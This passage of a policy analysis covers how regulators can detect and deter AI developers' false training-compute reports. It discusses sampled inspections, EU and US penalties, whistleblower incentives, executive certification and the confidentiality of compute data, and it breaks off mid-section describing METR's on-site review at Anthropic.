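Inspectors can avoid this by sampling chip-hours. They pick a random chip and a random hour in the quarter, and ask what that chip was doing. The hidden 18.4 days make up about 20% of a 90-day quarter on the example's cluster, so 14 picks would give a 96% chance of landing in them at least once. If the 20,000 chips belonged to a fleet of 100,000, the hidden share would be about 4%, and the inspectors would need 72 picks for a 95% chance. They should also check all the largest jobs, since a run of 10^25 FLOP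 can't be among the small ones unless the developer has split it up.

### Does surprise make a difference?

The best direct test of unannounced inspections, in Danish hospitals, found no statistically significant effect. *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) randomly assigned 12 hospitals to surprise visits and 11 to announced ones. Nine trained surveyors checked the hospitals against 113 indicators of quality and safety, producing more than 16,000 measurements. Compliance in the two groups differed by less than one percentage point.

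One likely reason is that a hospital can't change much in a few weeks. Staff who don't follow a procedure for handing over patients won't learn it in that time. The surveyors also weren't looking for fraud. With only 23 hospitals, the trial could also have missed a small effect.

Makofske (2019), in *Inspection regimes and regulatory compliance*, studied restaurant inspections in Las Vegas, where one casino may contain several kitchens. Health inspectors come without warning, but once they have visited one kitchen, the others can expect them. He found better compliance where kitchens could anticipate the visit, which suggests that they fix problems as soon as they hear that an inspector is in the building. This was not a randomised trial, however, and inspectors may simply have reported fewer violations at the kitchens they visited later. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez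 and Toffel, 2020) found that food inspectors report about 3% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, perhaps because they get tired.

Air pollution monitoring provides evidence on the effect of advance notice that inspector fatigue cannot explain. Many American monitoring stations measure fine particles only once every six days, on dates that the government publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to compare those days with the others and found about 1.6% less pollution on monitored days. The effect is small on average, but polluters can produce it just by following the published schedule, without tampering with a monitor.

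A compute log seems more like the kitchens than the hospitals, because a developer can change it in minutes and has a clear reason to do so. The number of chips in a hall is more like a hospital's routines. A regulator could therefore announce visits to count chips and inspect only the logs unannounced. If the developer deposits a hash of its log every day, there is less need for unannounced log inspections too.

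Inspections can also work by changing what companies do afterwards. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety agency had inspected at random between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% after an inspection and their cost by 26%, with no sign of lost jobs or sales. The study measured the effect of being inspected, so it doesn't show whether advance warning would have weakened that effect.

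Random selection would suit compute claims because it catches developers nobody suspects and meets the American test for a warrant, but inspections would need to be reasonably frequent. If a regulator visited two of six large developers at random each year, each developer would have about a 30% chance of going three years without a visit, and by then it might have deleted the logs.

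## Penalties for false or missing information

The threat of an inspection gives a developer a reason to report honestly only if the penalty for lying outweighs the gain. The EU can, at least in law, impose a large fine for a false compute figure. American fines are mostly small, although some people who lie could go to prison.

### The EU ceiling

Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, this maximum applies whether the provider breaks a duty in the Act, ignores an Article 91 request, supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refuses access for an evaluation.

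Article 101 does not support the lower maximum that Christoph gives for ignoring an information request or denying access, which is 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Those figures probably come from Article 99(5), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, which concerns false answers to national authorities and to the bodies that certify products. Since July 2026 they have also applied to false answers to the AI Office about the AI systems it supervises. A company therefore risks a fine of up to 1% of its turnover for misleading the Office about its chatbot, but up to 3% for misleading it about the model behind the chatbot.

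The Commission can fine a provider for negligence, without proving that it lied. For example, a provider that calculated its training compute using a chip's peak speed for the wrong number format could be fined if it should have noticed the mistake. The fine must be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and the Commission must take account of promises the provider made under a code of practice. Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond. If the provider appeals, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

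The developer in the example would have broken the Act by failing to give notice of the model and by writing 11.6 days in its documentation. Repeating that figure in reply to a request would be a further breach. It is unclear whether the maximum fine applies to each breach separately.

The ceiling is a weak deterrent for companies with little revenue. Because 3% of turnover exceeds €15 million only when turnover is above €500 million, a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing can be fined at most €15 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent the example's 20,000 chips for less than three weeks. Christoph calculates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion. That assumes the Commission can count the whole group's turnover, but a subsidiary that develops the models might argue that only its own counts.

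Besides fining a provider, the Commission can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could cost the provider far more than the fine, but a false figure alone would rarely justify one. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of false information.

### How long a false figure remains punishable

Under Article 10 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission has five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine. The five years restart with each investigative step, including a request for information or access, an invitation to a structured dialogue, and the opening of proceedings. But the total can't exceed ten years, not counting time the case spends in court.

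If the developer sends a false answer on 1 February 2027 and the Commission does nothing, in February 2032 it loses the power to fine the developer for that answer. Sending another request in February 2031 would extend the deadline to February 2036, and a further step could extend it only to February 2037. Under Article 11, the Commission has five years to enforce a decision once it is final, and steps to collect the money restart that period too.

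The five-year limitation period for a continuing breach begins only when the breach ends. The Commission treats the breach as complete when a company submits a false statement in a merger filing, and would probably treat a false compute figure the same way. But if a provider fails to notify a model, the Commission could argue that the breach continues until the provider notifies it, while the provider would reply that the breach was complete when the two-week deadline passed.

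The long period helps most with evidence from people, since an engineer who leaves the company in year four can still report a training run from year one. It helps less with records, which may no longer exist by then.

### Fines for misleading or obstructing the Commission

Article 101 has been enforceable for only four months, so the best guide to its use is how the Commission has punished similar conduct in merger and competition cases. Fines for such conduct in those cases are capped at 1% of turnover.

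When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) explains that the matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it. The Commission counted two infringements because Facebook had given the misleading information twice, in its notification and in reply to a request. It reduced the fine because Facebook admitted the breach. The merger remained approved because the Commission had also considered what would happen if matching were possible.

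The General Electric case is closer to a false compute claim, because it also concerned technical work that only the company could see. In January 2017 GE asked for permission to buy LM Wind Power, a maker of turbine blades, and stated that it had no offshore turbine in development more powerful than its 6-megawatt model. Nine days later a customer wrote to the Commission, unprompted, about GE's offshore plans. The Commission asked GE for its letters to customers and found that GE had been offering them a 12-megawatt turbine since December. After a second request, GE handed over more than 350 internal documents showing steady work on the project.

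The European Commission fined GE €52 million in *Case M.8436* (2019) for giving incorrect information about a merger, and conceded that it would probably not have discovered the error without a customer's letter. GE argued that the error was inadvertent, that it had relied on its lawyers and that the merger would have gone through anyway, but none of this reduced the fine. A developer that blamed its engineers for a false token count could expect a similar response, and might not escape a penalty by showing that its model was harmless.

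The process can be slow. The Brussels Times' *EU slaps €40m penalty for false claims in construction sector merger* (2026) reports that in the newest case, in October 2026, the Commission fined the Irish building-materials company Kingspan €40 million for giving incorrect and misleading information in a 2021 merger review. The Commission had opened the investigation in November 2022 and sent its objections in March 2024. Kingspan had meanwhile abandoned the purchase, according to The Irish Times' *Kingspan faces €40m fine over abandoned deal for Slovenian rival* (2026).

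Regulators have also fined companies for interfering with inspections. In 2006 inspectors sealed a room at the German energy company E.ON overnight and found the seal damaged the next morning. E.ON suggested that vibrations or a cleaning product might have caused the damage. The Commission fined it €38 million in 2008, and Freshfields cites the case as a warning to other companies. The Commission did not have to show that anyone had entered the room or removed a document. A similar rule for compute records would let a regulator punish a company for a broken hash chain without proving what the missing entries contained.

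During a raid in 2023, a senior employee of International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF) intentionally deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024). The Commission fined IFF €15.9 million for this. In November 2026, it fined the world's largest fragrance producers €471.9 million for a cartel, according to EUbusiness' *EU fines international fragrance cartel €471.9m for breaching antitrust rules* (2026). If the fine for deleting evidence is so much smaller than the fine for the offence it might prove, a guilty employee may be tempted to delete it. Article 101 of the EU AI Act partly avoids this problem because it sets the same maximum fine for obstruction and the underlying breach.

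In 2025, the Commission fined a company, Eurofield, for an incomplete reply to an ordinary competition request for the first time. The fine was only €172,000 after a 30% reduction for cooperation, according to A&O Shearman's *EC imposes unprecedented fine for the provision of incomplete information*. Eurofield had known that officials suspected its first answer was incomplete. Suppliers, customers and competitors also risk fines for misleading answers in competition cases (HSF Kramer, 2025). By contrast, Article 91 of the AI Act does not apply to the cloud company.

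The table compares the fines with each company's size. Apart from Eurofield's, the shares are rough calculations from annual revenue.

| Company | Conduct | Fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2017 | Misleading merger information | €110 million | 0.4% |
| General Electric, 2019 | Incorrect merger information | €52 million | 0.05% |
| Kingspan, 2026 | Misleading merger information | €40 million | Just under 0.5% |
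| IFF, 2024 | Deleted messages | €15.9 million | 0.15% |
| Eurofield, 2025 | Incomplete reply | €172,000 | 0.3% |

### Small American fines and the risk of prison

Section 1001 of the US federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. An individual can go to prison for up to five years. A company can be fined up to $500,000 or twice what it gained from the crime, whichever is greater. The statement doesn't have to be required or made under oath, so an executive who volunteers a false compute figure to the Commerce Department could be prosecuted.

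A false statement made only to a Californian agency, or to a private auditor with no federal role, would normally fall outside section 1001. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the person knew the figure was false. This would be fairly easy in the example, because somebody changed 30 days to 11.6. It would be much harder if a developer left out synthetic data and the question was unclear about whether to count it.

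The Defense Production Act separately punishes willful defiance of a section 705 order with a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. General sentencing law may raise the maximum fine to $200,000 for a company. A frontier developer could easily afford either fine, but the person responsible would have reason to fear a prison term.

California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature originally passed. A state could seek a larger total by counting several violations, but it would have to show that a false compute figure broke the law. The clearest case would be a false answer on New York's disclosure form, if the state's new office decides to ask for training compute.

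Lying to investors is riskier. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 prohibits materially misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities, and it applies to private companies raising money as well as listed ones. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison for an individual and a fine of up to $25 million for a company. Investors can also sue for their losses, which may far exceed the fine.

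The false figure must matter to a reasonable investor, though. Many investors would care that the company was hiding a breach that could cost it 3% of turnover, even if few cared whether a model used 8 × 10^24 or 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A figure sent confidentially to a regulator would probably not mislead investors, which is a reason to publish compute summaries where securities law applies, as Dean and Larsen propose.

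### When lying pays

Suppose a developer has a turnover of €10 billion, so the maximum EU fine is €300 million, and a false compute figure would save it €50 million. A company that cared only about money would lie unless:

chance of being caught and fully fined × €300 million > €50 million

The chance therefore has to exceed one in six.

A developer could plausibly save €50 million even if the paperwork is cheap, because it may also be able to release its model sooner. A model with annual revenue of €1 billion brings in about €19 million a week. Skipping the evaluations that the AI Act requires above the threshold, and so releasing the model three weeks earlier, would add about €58 million in revenue, though less in profit.

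The one-in-six result depends on the Commission imposing the maximum, which it did in none of the cases above. With smaller fines, the required chance rises quickly:

| Fine as a share of turnover | Fine | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, the maximum | €300 million | 17% |
| 1% | €100 million | 50% |
| 0.4%, similar to Facebook's | €40 million | Not even certainty is enough |
| 0.05%, similar to GE's | €5 million | Not even certainty is enough |

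The last two rows may be too pessimistic, because Article 101's ceiling is three times as high as the one in merger cases. If the Commission applied the fraction of the ceiling it used for Facebook, the fine would be about €130 million and the required chance about 38%. With the fraction it used for GE, the fine would be €15 million, still far less than the company saved by lying.

Delay weakens the threat further. Kingspan paid about five years after its false statements. For a company that values money today 10% more than money a year from now, a €300 million fine in five years is worth €186 million today, and the chance of a fine needed to deter it rises to 27%. But a developer that gets caught may also have to do the evaluations it skipped. If it then loses the whole €50 million it had saved, a one-in-seven chance of an immediate maximum fine would be enough to deter it.

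For a laboratory with less than €500 million in turnover, no fine under Article 101 could outweigh a saving of €50 million. The Commission would have to rely on its power to restrict the model, or on the laboratory's fear of losing customers and investors.

Nobody knows how likely a false statement is to be detected. GE's came to light through a customer's letter and Facebook's after a public announcement, but there is no count of the companies that were never caught. Random inspections would at least give the regulator some control over the chance of detection. If it inspected two of six large developers each year and its inspectors recognised a false figure half the time, each developer that lied would have a one-in-six chance of being caught in any year, which is just enough to match the maximum fine.

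### Giving employees a reason to speak up

Reports from colleagues may be the cheapest way to raise the chance of detection. Suppose 50 people know that the training run lasted a month. If they decide independently, each needs only about a 0.36% chance of reporting it for the chance of at least one report to reach one in six. But their decisions are linked, because they have the same employer, often own its shares, and may all fear that managers will identify the source. Even if someone does report it, the report may not lead to a fine.

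Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive prohibits retaliation, and an employer that dismisses a whistleblower must prove that it had another reason. But the directive takes effect through member states' national laws, so an engineer employed in San Francisco may not be able to rely on it. The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 probably doesn't cover the engineers who schedule training jobs either.

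The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers for useful information. If a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, they can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. An engineer whose evidence led to a $50 million penalty could get $5 million to $15 million, enough to make up for a lost career. The AI Act offers no such reward. A reward would probably attract some weak or malicious tips, but a regulator could check most claims about the length of a training run against a single scheduler log.

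### Named officers and daily penalties

A fine on the company mainly hurts its shareholders, while the person who changed the compute figure may keep a bonus for releasing the model early. In GE's case, a lawyer signed the declaration that the filing was correct, but only the company was liable.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US-listed company must personally certify its financial reports. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the act was willful. A compute certificate could work the same way. The chief executive and the head of training infrastructure would sign a statement giving the chips, dates, measured utilisation and counting rules, and confirm that they had compared it with the scheduler log.

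Requiring executives to certify information does not guarantee a conviction if it is false. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under the Sarbanes-Oxley rule. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. Certification may do more good inside the company, because an executive who has to sign will often make subordinates sign for their parts first. The developer in the example would then need several people to put the same lie in writing.

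The EU already has part of this system. Under Article 14 of the implementing regulation, anyone who sends documents to the Commission electronically must use a qualified electronic signature, which identifies the signatory and has the legal force of a handwritten one. But the signatory can be an outside lawyer, and Article 101 allows fines only on providers. Britain's Online Safety Act offers a stronger model. It lets the regulator, Ofcom, require an online service to name a senior manager responsible for answering an information request, and that manager can face prosecution if the company fails to comply.

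Daily penalties put pressure on a developer that refuses to hand over a log, but they don't work against a convincing lie, because the regulator thinks it already has the information it asked for. Article 101 of the EU AI Act mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount, but the only power it lists is to impose fines. The Commission would therefore struggle to justify a daily penalty on a model's developer. It could fine the developer for refusing, but only after the full procedure.

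For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c*. For a developer with an annual turnover of €10 billion, that is about €1.4 million a day. Turkey's competition authority has imposed a higher daily rate. A&O Shearman's *Spotlight on procedural compliance* reports that the authority fined the biotechnology company Novonesis 0.1% of turnover for false and incomplete information, and added 0.05% for each further day. At that daily rate, the same developer would owe €5 million a day, and after ten days of withholding a scheduler log, the daily fines would equal the €50 million it had hoped to save.

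## How regulators must keep compute data secret

A developer that hands over its scheduler log to avoid a fine can no longer control who reads it. The harm this could cause depends on which figures get out. Total compute is less useful to a competitor than the figures used to calculate it. In the example, the true total of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would not reveal what the developer had built, because it could come from a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 34.6 trillion tokens or from one with twice the parameters and half the tokens.

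| Figure | In the example | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | 20,000 | How much hardware the developer commits to one model |
| Token count | 34.6 trillion | How much training data it has |
| Utilisation | 40% | How efficiently it runs its cluster |
| Run dates | 30 days | Roughly when the model will be ready to sell |

These figures reveal more in combination. Dividing the total compute by six times the token count gives the number of parameters, and the total compute, chip count and dates together give the utilisation. A regulator that has published the total compute could therefore reveal the utilisation by later releasing the chip count and dates, even if it blacked out the utilisation itself.

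A developer's utilisation figure could be valuable to a competitor. The run took 14.4 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation and would have taken 19.2 million at 30%. At $2 per chip-hour, a competitor stuck at 30% would learn that it could save almost $10 million on a run of this size, though not how to do it.

### What the Commission may collect and keep

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work. They must have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

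A developer could cite the word "necessary" and offer only the log entries labelled as training for the disputed model. The Commission could insist on seeing the other entries to check for mislabelled training, but it would find it harder to justify demanding the code behind every experiment on the cluster.

The duty to delete could make reopened cases harder to investigate. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of false information, but by then both it and the developer may have deleted the log. If the Commission kept the log's hash, it could at least check any copy that the developer still had against it.

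Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because regulators may disclose only what is strictly necessary, while a company often only has to assert that something is confidential. The claim about disclosure seems to misread the article, which applies "strictly necessary" to what authorities request, not to what they disclose. The worry about companies' assertions was reasonable in July 2025, but a year later the implementing regulation gave the Commission ways to test them, at least once it has opened proceedings.

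Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids EU officials from disclosing professional secrets, including information about companies' business relations and costs, even after they leave their jobs. The implementing regulation extends this duty to the outside experts whom the European Commission appoints to evaluate a model.

Someone harmed by a breach of confidentiality can sue the EU for damages. In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission documents about its vitamin business. Commission officials later passed copies of some documents to the company, which used them to identify him. Swiss police arrested him, and a court convicted him of economic espionage. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half of his losses. Adams had to bear the other half, partly because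 he had not warned the Commission that the documents could identify him. An engineer who reports a training run could be identified in the same way if only a few people had access to the log she sends.

### Requests from the public

Under Regulation 1049/2001, anyone who lives in the EU and any company with a registered office there, including a competitor's subsidiary, can ask the Commission for a document. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If only part of a document is sensitive, the Commission must release the rest.

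The Commission can usually refuse requests for investigation files without reviewing each document. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), an energy company wanted the file of a cartel case so that it could claim damages. The Court of Justice allowed the Commission to presume that releasing the file would harm the companies' commercial interests and the Commission's investigations. A requester can rebut the presumption for a particular document, but this is hard without having seen it. One reason for the ruling was that competition law has its own rules on who may see a file. The AI Act's implementing regulation now contains similar rules, so the courts would probably extend the presumption to an investigation of a compute claim.

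The rules are less clear for documentation that a developer supplied outside an investigation. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), a drug company tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a clinical study report on a treatment for muscular dystrophy. The Court of Justice held that the agency did not have to presume the report confidential, and that the company had to explain specifically how releasing each part would harm it. Under that approach, a developer could probably keep its token count confidential but might struggle to do the same for its total compute. No EU court has decided which approach applies to the AI Act.

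### Who may read the file in a case

Before the Commission fines a developer, it must let the developer see the evidence, which may include other companies' secrets. Usage records that a cloud company volunteered might show its prices. If the Commission compared the developer's utilisation with that of its rivals, the evidence would include the rivals' figures.

Article 8 of the implementing regulation sets two levels of access to the Commission's file. Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the developer can ask for every document cited in them, with secrets blacked out. A small group of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, called a confidentiality ring, can normally read the whole file without redactions. They may not tell the developer what it contains or use it for anything except the case and related proceedings. The Commission decides whether they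 read it electronically or at its own premises.

Members of the confidentiality ring can't be employed by the developer at the time the Commission sets the ring's terms. If they join the developer or one of its competitors during the investigation or the three years after it, they must inform the Commission and assure it that they no longer have access to the documents. The rule doesn't stop them from taking the job. There are so few cluster engineers that a ban might leave nobody willing to join a ring, but experts who no longer have the documents may still remember a rival's utilisation.

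The ring also makes it harder for the developer to defend itself. Suppose its outside expert reads that a rival reached 45% utilisation on similar chips. The developer's engineers may know why the comparison is unfair, but the expert can't ask them about it. The expert has a week after getting access to ask the Commission to give the developer a non-confidential version or to admit another outside expert, and the Commission agrees only in exceptional cases. It can also withhold a document from the ring if the harm from disclosure would outweigh the benefit to the defence.

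Companies that volunteer documents for proceedings agree that the developer's side may get access to them under these rules, so a cloud company might hesitate to volunteer its invoices.

Under Article 9, the Commission can set a deadline for a company to mark the information it considers confidential, justify each claim, supply a redacted version and briefly describe what it has removed. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

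The Commission can redact a decision and still show the evidence for it. Suppose the decision originally said, "The provider used 20,000 chips from 3 March to 2 April." The public version could say "[15,000–25,000] chips for [more than 25] days". At 40% utilisation, even the lowest figures in those ranges give 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so readers could see why the Commission thought the model was over the threshold.

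If the Commission rejects a claim of secrecy, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it must tell the company and give it a week to object. It can then overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing anything, so that the company can go to court first. The chemical company AKZO had no such chance in the 1980s, when the Commission gave a small British competitor documents that AKZO considered secret. In *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986), the Court of Justice annulled the decision to hand them over, but the competitor had already read them. A week is still very little time to get an emergency order from a judge.

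The protections in Article 9 apply to information the Commission obtains for proceedings it has formally opened. A developer that sends a log in reply to a request made before then would have to rely on Article 78 and the officials' duty of secrecy.

### American public-records law

If a new order under section 705 of the Defense Production Act required developers to report their training compute to a federal agency, anyone could request the figures under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). But FOIA's Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information.

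The meaning of "confidential" changed in 2019 because of a dispute about food stamps. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each of about 321,000 shops received from food stamps. At the time, courts generally treated information that companies had to submit as confidential only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. After a two-day trial, a judge found the evidence of harm speculative and ordered the release. According to the US Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, the Department of Agriculture decided not to appeal, so the Food Marketing Institute, a trade group for grocers, intervened and appealed instead.

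In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*, the Supreme Court abandoned the harm test. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is required.

Most developers would easily meet this test for token counts and run dates. A developer that had already published a model's total compute could not claim it was secret. The agency can also affect the outcome in advance because, under the Justice Department's guidance, information loses its confidential character if the agency has warned that it will publish it. On its form, the agency could promise to keep the chip count secret and state that it will publish whether the model is above 10^26 FLOP.

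Varadarajan (2024), in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, criticises the new test for deferring too much to companies' own habits of secrecy, but finds two later rulings that limit it:

- In a 2023 case about the drug used in federal executions, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that information must be commercial in itself. The government had not shown that suppliers' names were commercial merely because bad publicity might cost them business.
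- In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the appeals court in New York relied on a 2016 amendment to FOIA. It held that an agency must also show that release would foreseeably harm the company's commercial or financial interests.

Under the first ruling, an agency would find it hard to withhold a finding that a developer had misreported its compute just because it was embarrassing. Under the second, the agency would have to explain how a competitor could use the figure, which is easy for utilisation but harder for total compute alone. The test isn't very demanding, though. In *Seife* the agency won, so a journalist did not get the redacted parts of studies of another muscular dystrophy drug. Courts elsewhere have also disagreed about the 2016 amendment. A federal judge in California held in 2019 that release harms a protected interest simply because the information is no longer private, an interpretation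 that gives the amendment no effect.

An agency that plans to release a company's information must generally warn the company first. The company can then sue to stop the release, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). In this kind of case, called a reverse-FOIA suit, the company usually relies mainly on the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority. Offenders lose their jobs and face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, according to Justia's *2015 US Code* (2015). Courts have read this law to cover at least as much as Exemption 4, so an agency usually can't choose to publish exempt information unless another law authorises it.

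Section 705 gives developers even stronger protection. A company only has to request confidential treatment, and the government then may not publish the information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defence. Under *50 U.S.C. § 4555* (FindLaw), an official who willfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Oxford Law Blogs' complaint about the EU, that a company only has to assert confidentiality, fits this American law much better.

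### Gaps in the state exemptions

California and New York have each exempted certain AI reports from their public-records laws, but neither state's list includes training compute, so compute figures fall under each state's general laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts incident reports, assessments of the risks from internal use, and employees' reports of violations. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments, including incident reports and assessment summaries that the state's new office shares with other parts of government.

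This makes little difference to a log that California's Attorney General has subpoenaed. A separate section of the state's Government Code makes it a misdemeanour for an investigating officer to disclose confidential business information from subpoenaed records, and the public-records law also exempts investigation files.

The New York Courts' *Matter of Verizon N.Y. Inc. v New York State Pub. Serv. Commission* explains that the state's general exemption from disclosure covers both trade secrets and business records whose release would cause substantial competitive injury. The competitive injury test resembles the one that the Supreme Court abandoned for federal records. If New York adds training compute to its disclosure form, a developer that wants to keep its total secret might have to show that release would cause such injury, and it could well fail.

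### When regulators lose what they hold

Developers have good reason to doubt that legal secrecy will keep hackers out. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency announced that hackers had broken into its systems and taken documents about the COVID-19 vaccine that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted for approval. Some of the documents appeared online the next month. The agency said the hackers had altered some of the correspondence before publishing it, in a way that could damage trust in vaccines. Somebody could also doctor a stolen scheduler log to make an honest developer look dishonest. The developer could prove the forgery if it had deposited daily hashes of its logs.

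Hackers have also obtained confidential data from American financial regulators. In 2016 they broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's system for company filings, and traders used unpublished results to make about $4 million. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, disclosed that intruders had been reading officials' emails, some of which discussed banks' financial condition. The intruders had access to about 150,000 messages over more than a year, according to press reports. JPMorgan Chase and BNY reportedly sent the regulator less information electronically after the breach, which made supervision harder.

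Staff can also be careless or dishonest. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said an employee had forwarded data on about 256,000 consumer accounts and confidential information about dozens of companies to a personal email address.

These cases suggest that a regulator should assume it will eventually lose some of the data it stores. They don't show that regulators are worse at security than the companies they supervise, since nobody has compared the two on equal terms. Losing the log and invoices from one training run would be unpleasant but bearable, but a central archive of every large developer's logs would be a far more attractive target. Regulators can limit the damage by collecting less, deleting sooner, or using technical safeguards that let them check a log without keeping a copy.

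### What the public can't see

Secrecy also protects regulators from criticism. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft and later approved it to fly again. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, asked for the documents behind the approval so that independent experts could review it. In 2023 the appeals court in Washington, D.C. let the agency withhold them, so outsiders could not check the FAA's work, which may have been excellent. Varadarajan notes that, in the court's view, Exemption 4 protects a company's information even in documents the government wrote.

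The same could easily happen with compute claims. If the Commission announced it had checked a developer's figure and found no problem, readers would not know whether officials had studied the scheduler log or only compared the developer's two estimates, which agree in the example even though both are false.

Both complaints have merit, but they mostly concern different information. A competitor wants the token count and the utilisation, while a citizen judging the regulator needs to know which figures it checked, against which records, and how many were wrong. The regulator can publish nearly all of what the citizen needs without revealing how anyone trains a model.

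### Publishing part of the answer

Regulators would reveal the least by publishing only whether a model's training compute exceeded a threshold. Article 52 of the AI Act already requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while respecting trade secrets. But readers can't reliably infer from the list whether a model exceeded the compute threshold, because listing also depends on other factors. The list could separately state whether each model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. This would reveal little that competitors could use, although readers would not know from a "no" whether anyone had checked.

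A range reveals a bit more. The regulator could use bands with edges at the legal thresholds, such as 3 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP and 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The entry for the example might be "10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, checked against the scheduler log and the cloud invoice." Even a competitor that knew the token count could work out the number of parameters only to within a factor of three.

Such a range would also have helped Vladimir Nesov estimate the training compute of Anthropic's Opus 4 models. If his later guess of 7 × 10^25 FLOP is right, a published band of 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 would have shown that his first estimate was at least three times too high. Ranges are less useful near a threshold. Given the 30% margin in the EU guidelines, the regulator should flag a figure of 9 × 10^24 as too close to the threshold to classify unless it has checked the underlying measurements.

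Industry-wide compute totals may reveal an individual developer's figure. If only two developers contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. Even with six, one very large training run could make up most of the total, which would then roughly reveal the run's size. California's first annual summary of incident reports, which must be anonymised, is due from 1 January 2027, and New York's from 2028. New York's office may add any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could include compute statistics, as long as they don't compromise trade secrets. With so few large developers, it would do better to publish how many figures it checked than averages.

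Regulators can release exact figures after a delay. The US Federal Reserve publishes the names of banks that borrowed from its discount window, and the amounts, about two years later, because immediate publication could start a run on a bank. In *Evonik Degussa v Commission* (2017), the Court of Justice held that business information at least five years old has normally lost its secrecy, unless the company shows that the information is still essential to its commercial position. Compute data probably becomes outdated sooner, since a utilisation figure for one generation of chips is of limited use to a company that has moved on to the next.

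A two-year delay would also be better than a five-year one because witnesses would have more time to come forward. If the Commission published the exact total, chip count and dates after two years, former employees and cloud engineers who remembered a longer training run would normally have three years to report it before the time limit for a fine ran out. After five years, they would probably be too late.

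## Checking a figure without taking the secrets away

A regulator that never holds a company's logs can't leak them. AI companies have already let outsiders read confidential records on site and publish only their conclusions. Weapons inspectors have worked under similar restrictions for decades. Researchers are also developing ways to check a compute total without showing anyone the records behind it.

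### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit evaluator, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data, including data on training compute. It took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

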